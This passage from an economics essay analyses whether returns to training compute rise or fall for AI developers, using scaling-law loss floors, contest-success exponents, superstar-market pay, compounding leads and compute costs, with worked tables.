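A language model's loss can't fall below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss falls as a power of training compute, but the exponent is so small that halving that remainder takes about 90 times as much compute.

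Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Better chips give both 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. The gap in loss between their models first widens and then shrinks, because both are approaching the same minimum loss.

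Under their formula, the gap in loss is widest about 3.3 years after the two developers start level, when the leader is using about 70 times as much compute as the other. After ten years the leader is using about 340,000 times as much, yet the gap has fallen to about 44% of its peak. After twenty years the gap is about 6% of its peak.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the test scores of models in one low price range were quickly converging with those of the best models at any price. When they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they had little data.

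A shrinking gap in loss doesn't necessarily mean a shrinking gap in reward. Gundlach and colleagues make an exception for competitive games, where a small difference in performance can strongly affect who wins, at least until play becomes nearly perfect. If Jones's Hex law applied to their two developers, with 70 times the compute and a *k* of 1.25, the leader would win about 99.5% of games just as its advantage in loss began to shrink. Its chance of winning would then keep rising, because it depends on the ratio of compute, which keeps growing. We shouldn't expect language models to follow the Hex law exactly, but the example shows that a leader's chance of winning can rise while its advantage in loss shrinks.

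In 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote *Meek Models*, generalised the argument. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the leader and the fixed-budget developer eventually disappears, and "mighty" if some gap remains. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, such as the win rate against human chess players. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the most powerful chess computer has almost no advantage over the phone against humans. Playing strength has no such limit in many games, so the computer would still beat the phone in a match between them.

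A mighty measure can still have falling returns. One example is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. If the model must get every step of a task right, halving its mistakes per step lets it handle a task about twice as long. Task length has no upper limit. But if the mistake rate falls with compute to the power 0.155, as loss does, doubling the training compute lengthens the task by only about 11%. The leader always stays ahead, but each extra unit of compute adds less task length than the last.

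The same small exponent makes returns fall on a fixed test. Fogelson and colleagues derive a formula for the share of questions a model gets right, assuming that each answer requires a series of correct tokens. With an exponent of 0.155, the formula gives rising returns to training compute only while the model answers fewer than about one question in 1,700 correctly.

### The same test for superstar pay

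A superstar market has no single prize, so returns to compute depend partly on how income grows with quality. If quality grows as compute to the power *b* and income grows as quality to the power *m*, then income grows as compute to the power *b* × *m*, and returns to compute rise only if *b* × *m* is greater than 1.

In Rosen's example of a performer whose costs rise steadily with the size of the audience, net revenue grows with the square of talent, so *m* is 2. Returns to compute then rise only if *b* is more than one half. Suppose an AI performer with one unit of compute has talent 4 and earns $80,000, as Rosen's performer would with that talent. The table shows what happens as the AI adds compute while everyone else stays the same.

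| Compute | Earnings if *b* = 0.4 | Gain from the last unit | Earnings if *b* = 0.6 | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80,000 | | $80,000 | |
| 2 | $139,300 | $59,300 | $183,800 | $103,800 |
| 3 | $192,700 | $53,400 | $299,000 | $115,200 |
| 4 | $242,500 | $49,900 | $422,200 | $123,300 |

Rewards are equally convex in talent in both cases. The cases differ only in how compute translates into talent, and that difference determines whether the fourth unit of compute is worth more or less than the second.

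If quality rose with compute only as slowly as the mistake rate falls in language models (*b* = 0.155), reward would have to grow with quality to a power *m* of about 6.5 for returns to compute to rise. In Rosen's model, *m* is that high only when each extra buyer costs hardly more to serve than the last. For a seller who can serve everyone at no extra cost, *m* is only 1, because its rent is proportional to its lead in quality. Its returns to compute therefore fall after it takes the lead, unless quality grows faster than compute.

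In this calculation, all the compute goes to quality, but an AI developer can also use compute to serve more buyers. Suppose buyers pay in proportion to quality, the developer can find more of them without cutting its price, and a better model costs no more to run. If the developer doubles its spending on both training and running the model, it serves twice as many buyers with a model about 11% better, and its revenue grows 2.23-fold. Revenue grows faster than spending, so returns to the whole budget rise even though returns to training alone fall steeply.

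This is the strongest version of Smith's argument about copying, and it depends on demand. Extra copies earn less when buyers run out or rivals cut prices. In some outcomes of the theoretical model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), much more powerful agents sell nothing to weaker ones. Fogelson and colleagues do not settle how revenue grows with compute, but they expect the answer to vary by industry.

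### Crowds and ceilings

With more competitors, returns to compute rise over a wider range, as returns to skill do. The table shows a competitor's chance of winning one prize against 99 rivals who each have one unit of compute.

| Competitor's compute | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.25 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 45.0% |
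| 4 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 7.0% | 20.2% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 5.7% | 8.7% | 26.7% | 92.9% |

With *k* equal to 1.25, as in Hex, returns keep rising until the competitor has about 6.8 times as much compute as each rival. Against a single rival, they stop rising once the competitor has a sixth as much compute as that rival. The rise is slight, though, with the second unit adding 1.3 percentage points and the sixth adding 1.6. With *k* equal to 1, returns still fall, but so slowly that a competitor would hardly notice. The exact figures depend on the long-tailed luck behind the difference form.

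Some games also have a ceiling on how well anyone can play. Anyone who knows noughts and crosses can draw against even the most powerful AI. In Hex, more compute stopped helping Jones's agents once they played perfectly. Larger games take more compute to play perfectly. Each time the Hex board grew by one row and one column, the compute needed was multiplied by seven.

Chess may have a ceiling of this kind because strong players so often draw. Suppose two programs draw 90% of their games and the better one wins all the rest. Its score is 55%, and more compute can raise that only by reducing draws. Unpredictable events limit forecasters in a similar way. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better than a good one, so more cognition would help little.

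### Rivals who respond

All these calculations hold the rivals' strength fixed. If everyone doubles their compute, nobody's chance of winning changes, so general progress in chips and algorithms doesn't improve a competitor's chances when its rivals benefit equally.

A partial response also matters. Suppose that whenever a competitor increases its compute by 10%, its only rival adds 5%. The competitor's odds then grow only half as fast, in percentage terms, so the effective *k* is half as large. If a rival matches a share *h* of each percentage increase, the effective value is

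*k* × (1 − *h*)

A contest with a *k* of 2 no longer has any range of rising returns once the rival matches half of every increase. In a contest with a *k* of 1.25, such as Hex, matching a fifth is enough. A competitor that estimates its returns while nobody is responding will therefore overestimate what more compute will earn once rivals respond.

### When winnings pay for more compute

Branwen's second argument is that small advantages compound, and whether they do depends on the same exponent, *k*. Suppose two competitors face each other in many small contests each year, split the year's prize money in proportion to their chances of winning, and spend all of it on compute for the next year. If one has *x* times as much compute as the other this year, it will have *x* to the power *k* times as much next year.

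If the exponent *k* is 1, a 10% lead stays at 10%. If *k* is 0.5, the lead falls to 5% after one year and keeps shrinking. If *k* is 1.25, it grows to 34% after five years, and the leader has 2.4 times as much compute as its rival after ten years and 15 times as much after fifteen. Naam's chain of AIs works the same way with an exponent of one half, so each gain is smaller than the last. Naam and Branwen could both be right if the exponent is below 1 for designing better minds and above 1 for winning contests.

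*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, a research organisation, presents a more detailed model of compounding. It follows two economies, one of which has an early lead in both the quality of its AI and how widely people use it. Each part of the lead would shrink on its own, as knowledge spreads and the follower catches up. But wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use.

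If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when the product of these two effects' strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which the two parts would otherwise shrink. If each part would shrink by 0.2 a year and both effects have a strength of 0.1, the first product is 0.01 and the second is 0.04, so an equal lead in both parts halves in about seven years. If both effects instead have a strength of 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's scenarios, the lead doubles every year. The model measures leads as logarithms, so when the lead doubles, an economy that was twice as rich as the other becomes four times as rich.

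A hardware shortage slows the leader but doesn't always help the follower, because the leader can spend part of its extra income on chips and data centres that the follower can't afford. With the stronger learning effect and the same depreciation rates for technology and hardware, the lead grows if this spending exceeds about 3.6% of national income a year on Sytsma's scale.

Sytsma has no historical evidence for how strong these effects are, so he tries values from zero to one. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. Its useful result is that an economy can pull away without self-improving AI, as long as the gains from use and investment outweigh the speed at which rivals catch up.

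Branwen also mentions investors, for whom an edge of 1% a year is worth a great deal. $1 billion grows to $7.6 billion in 30 years at 7% a year, to $10.1 billion at 8% and to $13.3 billion at 9%. The second extra percentage point is worth more than the first, so compounding makes the reward convex in the edge. But returns to compute rise only if the edge doesn't become too hard to improve. If each doubling of compute adds five percentage points to the growth rate, final wealth shows rising returns to compute after about 14 years. If each doubling adds half a point, that takes about 140 years, and few investment strategies could keep absorbing the extra money for that long.

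### What the compute costs

A competitor pays for compute in dollars, so the exponent for dollars is the one that matters. If chips are scarce and doubling the budget buys only 1.7 times the compute, a *k* of 1.25 for compute becomes about 0.96 for dollars, and returns fall slightly instead of rising. A volume discount makes the exponent for dollars higher than the one for compute.

Rising returns also make small experiments misleading. Suppose a contest has a prize of $1,000, compute costs $500 a unit, and the only rival has one unit and doesn't respond. The table shows a competitor's average net reward.

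| Competitor's compute | Net reward if *k* = 1 | Net reward if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $75 | −$121 |
| 0.5 | $83 | −$191 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.4 | −$117 | $93 |
| 2 | −$333 | −$59 |

With *k* equal to 1, returns on compute are highest at the start, and the competitor makes the most profit by buying about 0.4 units. With *k* equal to 4, it loses money on any small purchase and makes the most profit at about 1.4 units. A quarter of a unit would lose it $121 on average, and if it gave up there, it would never find the profitable amount. If compute cost $600 a unit, no amount would be profitable with *k* equal to 4, and the competitor should stay out.

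The rival faces the same choice, which reduces what either can earn. In a contest with a *k* of 1.25, two equal competitors who both spend as much as is worthwhile use up about 62% of the prize between them. Cheaper compute doesn't help them, because each buys more of it and they spend the same share of the prize as before.
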